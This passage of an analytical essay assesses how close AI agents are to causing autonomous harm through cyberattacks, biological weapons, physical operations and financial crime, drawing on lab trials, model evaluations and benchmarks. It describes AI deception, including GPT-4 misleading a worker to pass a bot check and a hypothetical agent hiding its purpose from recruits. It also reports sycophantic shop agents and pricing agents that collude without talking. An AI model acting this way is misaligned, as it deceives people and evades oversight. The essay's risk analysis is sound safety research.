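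For the theft of digital assets, taking control may be almost the whole operation. Causing lasting disruption to a region's electricity or water is harder, because engineers will repair the damage and may run equipment by hand. The attacker would have to predict their response, and might learn only after days whether the disruption had lasted. An agent can complete Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial system, but AISI's published results for it don't measure how long real operators would need to restore service.

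A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest cyber risk level, if it can develop working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given a general goal. Neither criterion requires a lasting effect, so a model can qualify without anyone having shown that it can stay hidden for months or keep a power grid down. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI says that the Zero Energy results support this rating.

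In November 2026, the head of the NCSC warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). People could do the slow parts of such attacks themselves, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign, so the attacks would not require agents that can handle those parts alone.

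## Are biological weapons limited by knowledge, laboratory skill or organisation?

Feedback is much slower in biology than in hacking. A result can take weeks, because living things grow and respond at their own pace and someone has to do the physical work. The forecast therefore puts biological weapons later than hacking. Researchers disagree about what has stopped the people who tried to make such weapons, and how much later the forecast should be depends partly on the answer.

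### Three explanations

Some people think the main barrier is information. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) describes a "standard narrative" in which a weapon is within reach of many people because science has simplified experiments that once took great skill, and dangerous biological agents exist in nature. This reasoning led a US commission to predict in 2008 that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No large biological attack came, but this is only weak evidence against the narrative, because perhaps very few people wanted to carry one out.

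Others think the main barrier is tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide it into muscle memory, expert judgement that people could write down but usually haven't, and communal knowledge, which exists only in the combined expertise of a group. They also estimate how long a beginner needs to acquire each skill:

| Skill | Time to learn |
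|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, base these estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that people overrate the barrier by treating all these skills as one. In their view, expert judgement is hard to acquire, but an attacker might not need it.

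The third explanation is organisation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and examined historical documents about other programmes. Her *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) concludes that development is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what its sponsors expected, however much they spend.

### The same programmes, read two ways

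Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African state programmes with the efforts of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards a lack of expertise as the greatest barrier to making biological weapons, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. Organisation matters because it determines whether one person's expertise reaches another. According to a review of the book, programmes that don't keep and share tacit knowledge have to solve problems their field has already solved. The reviewer also concludes from it that a project with several phases should integrate them closely.

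A government that hides a biological weapons programme has good reason to keep its teams apart, so that one leak doesn't expose everything. But the team that takes over a process then can't easily ask the people who developed it why it keeps failing.

The organisational explanation is therefore partly about skill, and we can't cleanly separate the two using historical cases. That would have required a failing programme to gain the missing experts without changing its organisation, or to reorganise without gaining any expertise.

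Aum Shinrikyo ran the best-known biological weapons programme outside government. It had money, premises and members with scientific training, and in 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, but its biological efforts caused no known deaths. Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study published by the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the group's strict hierarchy helped its leaders start and fund the weapons programmes but distorted their development and assessment.

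These cases are also consistent with greater concern about biological weapons. Armies wanted weapons with predictable effects, while a terrorist might settle for any serious harm, so a programme that fell short of military requirements may still have become dangerous. Another group could also be better managed. Danzig and colleagues themselves compared the risk from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers of the gun are empty but some are loaded.

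A comparison of known programmes may also leave out some that did better, because even a large programme can stay hidden for years. According to the Arms Control Association, outsiders knew very little about the American and Soviet programmes between 1972, when countries began signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, and 1989, when the first Soviet weapons scientist defected. All five cases also predate language models, so they show what stopped people who did not have round-the-clock access to an expert adviser.

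### Beginners with and without AI

Language models let researchers test the information explanation directly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). If information were the main barrier, beginners with such a model should do much better in a laboratory than beginners without one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work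 out which equipment and supplies they needed. They attempted five tasks that together modelled a demanding piece of laboratory work, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

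Other measures suggest that the models did help. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of people with models than without reached 21 of them. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video shows movements that are hard to describe in text.

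One result suggests that hands-on skill is not always the obstacle. Hong and colleagues expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of participants without AI models completed it, compared with 68.8% of those with them.

In November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a second analysis of the trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It looked at a task in which participants had to make choices at a computer before they started the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having made the right choices, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made it look as though people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

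According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so some of what looked like missing skill was missing knowledge. The 41% may overstate how many of all the participants would have succeeded with a workable plan, because those who found one may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit.

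Models help beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that beginners with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, notes that their accuracy was still only about 17%, up from 5%. Models working alone often did better than the beginners using them.

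None of these experiments tests the organisational explanation. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. A group starting from nothing would have to do all of that itself.

### What AI companies test before release

Anthropic publishes a biology assessment with each major model, and both of its thresholds concern how much a model can help people. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it instead of a world-leading specialist to develop new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 as a precaution, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude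 Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions.

One exercise behind the Mythos 5.1 decision tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts on plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

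This matters for the organisational explanation because a group that can replace a missing specialist with a model has one fewer person to recruit and manage. But it was a planning exercise with a harmless goal, and nobody carried out the plans.

Plans made with these models also tend to have practical flaws. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others carried them forward. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its assessment of the newer Mythos 5.2, that no plan from any of these exercises had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In the same assessment, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Models apparently help people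 produce plans much faster, but experts don't expect those plans to work.

Anthropic also tests models without a human partner. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of illustrated virology questions, on which experts averaged 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 on these notable. These tests come closer to measuring autonomous capability, but only for the written part of the work.

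Some outsiders doubt that the tests are good enough. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. It asks for new tests, larger exercises with people, and independent assessments of the risk.

### Choosing the next experiment

Doing research alone requires deciding what to try next, which agents still do poorly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this with 20 tasks built from the private records of drug and genetics research. The agent sees everything the laboratory knew when it made a decision and must choose a next step. The researchers grade its answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

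Of the five agents tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The five were fairly good at interpreting past results. They met 47% of the criteria about what something was, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The agents don't seem to have failed for lack of knowledge. Reilly and colleagues went back to five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence already in the records. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. In one of these tasks, four of the five agents had designed the crucial experiment, which tested whether an effect caused a result or merely accompanied it, but had ranked it second. Agents in the wholesaler simulation also often wrote down the right diagnosis and didn't act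 on it.

The hints may make the agents look more capable than they are, though. Knowing which piece of evidence matters is a large part of scientific judgement, so a person who supplies that sentence has done some of the agent's work. The researchers ran each hinted task only once, and they had reworked any task that a model passed too easily. A laboratory's actual choice is also not always the best one. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that agents need it.

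| Evidence | Who does the work | Capability measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Beginners in a laboratory | Assisted | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang | Beginners at a computer | Assisted | About four times as accurate with models |
| Anthropic's crop exercise | Biologists with a model | Assisted | General teams nearly matched expert teams |
| Anthropic's virology questions | A model alone | Autonomous, on paper | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
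| Reilly and colleagues | An agent alone | Autonomous, on paper | Best agents met 41% of the criteria |

### What automated laboratories change

An automated laboratory uses machines to move, mix and measure samples. If an agent can control one, it no longer needs a skilled person for those steps, and it doesn't have to consider whether someone made a mistake in them. The physical work that gives microbiologists a low score on the index of learnable jobs would then matter less.

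AI models can already direct a series of real experiments. OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory technique over several rounds. In each round, the model proposed changes, analysed the results and used them to plan the next. OpenAI chose this technique partly because its ingredients are controlled, unlike those of living cells, and because it has one clear measure of success. This gives the model dense and reliable feedback, which much of biology lacks.

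Machines also can't speed up the biology. Reilly and colleagues describe experiment time as irreducible, because cells grow and respond at their own pace and each experiment uses up weeks and materials. Suppose one round of an experiment takes 21 days: 5 for handling, 2 for waiting on supplies and 14 for growth and testing. If machines cut the handling to 1 day, a laboratory could complete about 21 rounds a year instead of 17. It could also test far more samples in each round, but, as with other parallel trials, that helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

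Using an automated laboratory may also involve another party. Unless the agent's user owns the machines, they belong to a company with its own rules about which customers and work it accepts.

### Early designs, late weapons

The five-attribute score shows how much the broad stages differ in structure. Each score is a rough judgement about a whole stage, and individual jobs within it could score higher or lower.

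| Stage | Parties | State | Delay | Density | Recoverability | Total | Knowledge | Bodily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | High | Low |
| Laboratory work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | High | High |
| Organisation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Medium | Medium |

An agent can design alone and discard a bad design without losing anything, but it has difficulty finding out which designs are bad. Software can evaluate a design in seconds, though often only laboratory work can confirm that the evaluation is right. Where software reliably predicts the real outcome, delay and density would both fall to 0, and so would the total. Agents should therefore master some kinds of design very early and others much later.

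Recent work on genome design shows how hard it can be to judge agents' progress. In 2025, researchers reported that an AI model trained on genetic sequences had designed working new viruses of a kind that infects only bacteria. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), an essay by a writer with academic training on such viruses, disputes how new they were. The developers had trained the model further on close relatives of a known virus, then prompted it with the beginning of that virus's genome. The essay compares this to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and praising it as a poet. The model was also a specialised tool that people operated, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent could manage such a project itself.

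Laboratory work scores higher mainly because it depends on suppliers, failed attempts use up time and materials, and results take weeks. Organisation scores highest because the people involved have to keep adjusting to one another for months or years, early choices of staff and premises limit later ones, and discovery could end the project. A weapon requires all three stages, so agents could become excellent at design without getting closer to producing a weapon alone.

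### Could a small group avoid the problem?

A few capable people who trust each other would need far less coordination than a state programme, because they could share everything they know by talking and would have no rival departments. Most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are governments with large ambitions, so her findings may not apply well to such a group.

On the five-part scale, a group like this might score 1 for parties instead of 2, which would lower the organisation total from 9 to 8. The slow feedback, the lasting effects of early choices and the consequences of being discovered would all remain. A small group also has fewer people to notice mistakes and fewer kinds of expertise, although a language model can now supply some of what is missing.

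For assisted capability, this is a serious objection. In its June 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and said its decision that the model fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. People with some training are also better able than beginners to catch a model's errors. Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research with Claude in September 2026, and the users were scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.

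The objection is a much weaker reason to expect autonomous capability sooner, because an agent acting alone has no trusted group. It would have to find people with the right skills, persuade them or hide its purpose from them, and keep them working for months, while any one of them could report it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though its leaders already had devoted followers.

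## How close are AI systems to running physical operations?

An agent with no loyal followers might use machines instead, since robots will not quit or report it. How much machines could do for it depends on the job. Controlling one machine, such as a robot that puts a box on a shelf, is different from directing many at once. Both are different from running an operation, which means organising people, transport and supplies over weeks to reach one result. If a hospital were moving to a new building, for example, a better robot would help with the lifting, but the hospital would still need to agree dates with the removal company, the ambulance service and its own surgeons.

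### Sorting brackets in a car factory

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. In its best-known test, humanoid robots at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers for the production line. A second model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robots' arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept.

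Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 has a 96% success rate, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. What counts as one success also matters. If 96% is the chance of placing a single bracket correctly, a robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only about 44% of the time.

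The same model does much worse at some other tasks. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Small differences between tasks can matter too. One robot running the previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

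A factory is also easier for a robot than someone else's kitchen, because the same few parts arrive in the same bins and engineers can move a lamp or a container if the robot keeps making a particular mistake. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test of humanoid robots, measured how much this familiarity helps. One leading control model succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at tasks from its training but only 25.2% of attempts at new ones. When both the task and the surroundings were new, the best model tested averaged 15.5%. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test of robot arms at a table, found a smaller drop, from 53.9% to 34.3%, when conditions no longer resembled the training. None of these results are for Gemini Robotics 2.5, but they show why a high score on one repeated job is weak evidence about work elsewhere.

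### Pianos, dishwashers and an overflowing sink

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

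The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in all 30 episodes of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of the 70 episodes of the other seven tasks. Across all the models, the robots got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

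A new room is therefore not always a problem if the model has practised the task. Handling awkward objects seems harder, and this also holds outside simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested an earlier Astra model on eight real robots without giving it any demonstrations.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
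| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Moving around and searching for things (one robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

These results count against the view that only coordination and delayed feedback make tasks hard, because they show that dexterity is a separate barrier. Inserting a plug involves nobody else, takes little time and quickly produces a visible result, yet the model failed all 11 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could still be over 20%, but that would be far below its rate for picking up blocks and bowls.

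Missing knowledge explains some of the other failures. With one pair of robot hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy, but succeeded in all three after a person wrote instructions for the grip. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a separate simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up badly until someone told it to use the handles. A person could supply hints like these for a job in one familiar room, but an agent working alone in many places would have to work them out itself.

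Task structure matters more once a robot can make lasting mistakes. In simulation, letting GPT-6 Astra take ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success on one set of tasks, because it could detect an error and retry. The simulator also paused while the model was computing. In that set, the normal step limit covered 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but an average episode took about 55 minutes of computing.

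Real robots cannot succeed this way. A gripper that touched the table too hard set off a safety stop, which usually ended the trial. Both of one robot's attempts to collect flowers ended because it overheated. On a real humanoid, the model's reasoning took up about 90% of each run, and a single handling task took more than an hour. Throughout the trials, a person stood by with an emergency stop.

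The research team also built a simulated flat where time keeps passing while the model thinks, and asked the robot to do tasks such as making breakfast. GPT-6 Astra left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but acted so slowly that the egg burned. It also pushed the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed.

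These few runs were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. As in the wholesaler simulation, the agents lost track of the effects of their earlier actions, but here the delay was seconds or minutes instead of weeks. The robot also often misread its feedback. It once wrongly judged that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image.

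### Groups of drones

A drone has an easier physical job than a household robot because it mostly flies through empty air. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their autonomous drone had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only its onboard camera, motion sensor and computer. But the researchers had trained it in a simulation of the same course, and it could not take off again after a crash, as the human pilots sometimes could.

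Software can also coordinate a group of drones. In exercises run by OFFSET, an American military research programme, one person supervised more than 100 flying and driving robots. The person chose a general task for part of the group, and the robots worked out their own routes. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues estimated the supervisor's mental workload and found that it rarely became excessive. Light shows with thousands of drones are poor evidence of software coordination, because people plan every drone's path in advance.

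In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces were using small groups of drones that adjusted to each other in flight. The software reduced the crew, but people still planned each mission and decided whether to attack.

| Function | Who usually does it |
|---|---|
| Holding a course and staying clear of other drones | Software |
| Dividing up an area and choosing routes | Software, within limits that people set |
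| Deciding what the group is for and approving the use of force | People |
| Charging, loading, repairing and replacing drones | People |

People may keep the final decision for reasons unrelated to the software's ability. US military policy, for example, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. An actor who ignored such rules might give the software more freedom, though the software would probably make more mistakes. It would be harder to do without people who maintain the drones, since drones run out of power and break.

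Google DeepMind's July 2026 models also let robots with different bodies share an understanding of a scene and hand work to one another, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

Drones that run the same software have no competing aims, and if their radio links fail, each can follow rules that engineers chose beforehand. Success in coordinating many drones is therefore weak evidence that an agent could manage ten removal firms.

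### A shop and a party in the park

The best evidence comes from trials in which agents ran real operations and people did the physical work. Most of the well-documented trials date from 2025, so the models involved are now old.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for a fee. The shop lost money. The model ignored an offer of \$100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost \$15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. At one point it said it would deliver orders in person. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them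 again within days.

These failures came from the model's poor judgement and its willingness to please customers, not from the people who filled the shelves, and some were easy to fix. In a second phase with newer models, Anthropic gave the agent better records and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. A second agent, acting as its manager, helped much less.

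A similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did worse in late 2025. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a games console, and used forged documents to convince it that its board had ordered the giveaways. The shop ended more than \$1,000 in debt. This was an unusually hard test because the reporters were trying to break the agent. But an agent running a harmful operation would also face people who wanted it to fail.

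Agents have also organised an event. In 2025, the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, asked four agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents spent several weeks preparing, partly because they wasted time on a contact list that one of them had made up. 23 people came to the event, which was held in a park in San Francisco. This was a real success at a task involving many parties, although it needed no paid staff or deliveries, and people following the project helped.

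In all three trials, the human helpers knew they were working with an AI, and most of them wanted the experiment to run. Nobody tested what the agent would do if the person with the keys stopped answering. The trials therefore probably make the work look easier than it would be for an agent that had to find its own staff. But GPT-6 Astra's lead in OptionWorld, the test of personal assistants, suggests that today's models are much stronger than those used in the trials. An agent may soon be able to run a shop well with a few reliable employees.

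### How the tasks score

The five-part score separates these jobs clearly. As before, the scores are rough judgements.

| Task | Parties | State | Delay | Density | Recoverability | Total | Bodily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object to a shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| Making breakfast in a strange kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | High |
| Surveying farmland with a group of drones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Medium |
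| Running a small shop through staff | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Medium |
| Moving a hospital | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | High |

Many of the steps in a hospital move are easy, and an AI agent could already draft the timetable. The move is difficult to manage because the steps depend on people who keep changing their plans, and some steps happen only once. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for months. A robot that drops a box can detect this within a second and pick the box up again, but a manager who books the wrong kind of lorry in March may not find out until June, on the one weekend when the surgeons have agreed to stop operating. By then the old building may have a new tenant, which would make the move hard to postpone.

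The drone survey has the same score as making breakfast, but software does the survey much better because flying over a field requires no hands. Moving an object scores 0, although robots still fail at many versions of it. A low score for a physical task therefore means only that coordination is not the obstacle, while a high score suggests that better hands would not be enough to automate it. The slow progress METR found in self-driving is hard to interpret for the same reason.

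### Two objections

Even if operations come late, physical harm may come earlier, because an agent can hire people instead of using robots. This clearly works for small jobs. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and got an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher helped the model, but paying someone for one well-defined job is now a routine task for an agent to attempt. Such a job scores only 1 for parties.

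Hiring people helps less with an operation, because it removes the need for robot hands but the agent still faces everything that makes the hospital move hard. If the project is harmful, workers who don't know its purpose are less likely to object, but they are also less able to notice and fix mistakes. State weapons programmes had much the same problem when they kept their teams apart. An agent could get better help by explaining more, but that would raise the risk that someone goes to the police.

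A willing human partner could take over much of this work, but the operation would then be assisted, not autonomous.

The other objection is right that physical harm need not come late, because a simple physical act needs no long operation. A single harmful act may involve one machine, need nobody else's consent and have an immediate result. It doesn't require a harmful aim either. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, once as written descriptions and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to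 real homes, but an accident like this is possible as soon as someone lets such a model control a capable robot.

The main limits on single acts are access to a machine and the skill to use it. The agent doesn't always need its own machine, since it may be able to break into equipment already in place, as agents have done with a simulated industrial control system. One act usually harms only one place, though a small failure can sometimes cause a large accident. Widespread, lasting damage normally requires coordinating many acts or responding to people who are repairing the damage, which involves the same difficulties as running an operation.

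Many robots running the same model could weaken this limit. A fault in the model could cause the same accident in a thousand homes, injuring a thousand people without any coordination. How soon that becomes a serious risk depends partly on how many people buy capable robots, which forecasters have repeatedly overestimated. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recount that a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and that in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020.

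## Which financial harms give agents fast feedback, and which do not?

An agent can commit many financial crimes entirely by computer, so the limits of robotics don't explain its failures at them. But these crimes differ a great deal in how soon the criminal learns whether they worked. A thief who drains the money from a badly written program sees it arrive within seconds, while a money launderer may find out two years later that a bank had reported the first transfer.

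| Harm | Parties | State | Delay | Density | Recoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a flawed automated contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mass fraud by message | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Keeping prices high alongside a rival's program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Long confidence fraud | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Market manipulation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Laundering a large sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

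These rough scores already take account of some of the results below, so a match between the two is not a successful prediction.

### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program that holds digital money and moves it according to fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can usually read the program, and no employee approves its payments, so a flaw may let a stranger withdraw other people's money. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of the blockchain, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing and a successful one immediately raises the attacker's balance on the copy. These copies can be very realistic. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces nine blockchains as they were at the time of 541 real attacks.

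In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent received a contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain, and had an hour to write a program that would increase its balance on that copy. With eight attempts at each contract, ten models between them exploited 207 of the 405. The models may have remembered some of these attacks from their training data, but Claude Opus 4.5 also exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers exploited after its training data ended.

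The researchers then ran two models on 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth \$3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost \$3,476, so a thief would have made a profit of only \$218. Four days after the agent found the flaws, a real attacker independently exploited one of them.

A newer version of the benchmark uses 12 thefts that became public after 1 January 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and stole \$35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. Anthropic's researchers estimate that the amount its newer models can steal in these tests has doubled every 0.7 months.

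The number of contracts an agent can exploit is probably a better measure of its ability than the amount of money it can take. Xiao and colleagues found that an attack's value depended mainly on how much the contract held, and that two contracts accounted for 92% of the value in their set of recent thefts. An agent's total can therefore jump because it exploited one more contract that happened to hold a lot of money.

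*EVMbench*, a similar test from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, helps show where feedback matters. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining money from contracts, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. Agents did worse at listing all the flaws in a program or repairing them. OpenAI points out that an agent trying to drain a contract can keep going until the money is gone, whereas agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one. Those agents get no feedback on how many flaws remain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark's conclusion that discovery is the main bottleneck, so contract theft scores 1 for density, not 0.

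The exact percentages are uncertain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, reviewed the dataset and found that at least four of the flaws it lists as serious could not be exploited in practice. OpenAI also notes that the most widely used contracts receive more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to attack.

SCONE-bench also leaves out thefts that depended on deceiving someone or obtaining a secret key, because Xiao and colleagues considered these beyond their agent. The results are therefore strong evidence about thefts that involve no other party but hardly any evidence about the excluded kinds, which include some of the largest cryptocurrency thefts. In February 2025, attackers took about \$1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after compromising a developer at one of its suppliers.

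### Rival sellers that never talk

Two shops can both earn more by keeping their prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Human sellers often secretly agree not to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models need such an agreement to keep prices high.

In each run, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It could write notes for its next round but could not send messages to its rival. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperation. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets, and rose further with the one that stressed profit and did not mention that a lower price sells more.

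Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under ordinary competition and 1.92 if one owner had controlled both firms. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, use a convenient measure of how much sellers or traders gain in this way:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

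where $\pi$ is their actual profit, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the profit under a single owner. For GPT-5.2, the three profits were 27.19, 22.29 and 33.75, so $\Delta$ was about 0.43. The agents captured 43% of the extra profit that perfect cooperation would have brought.

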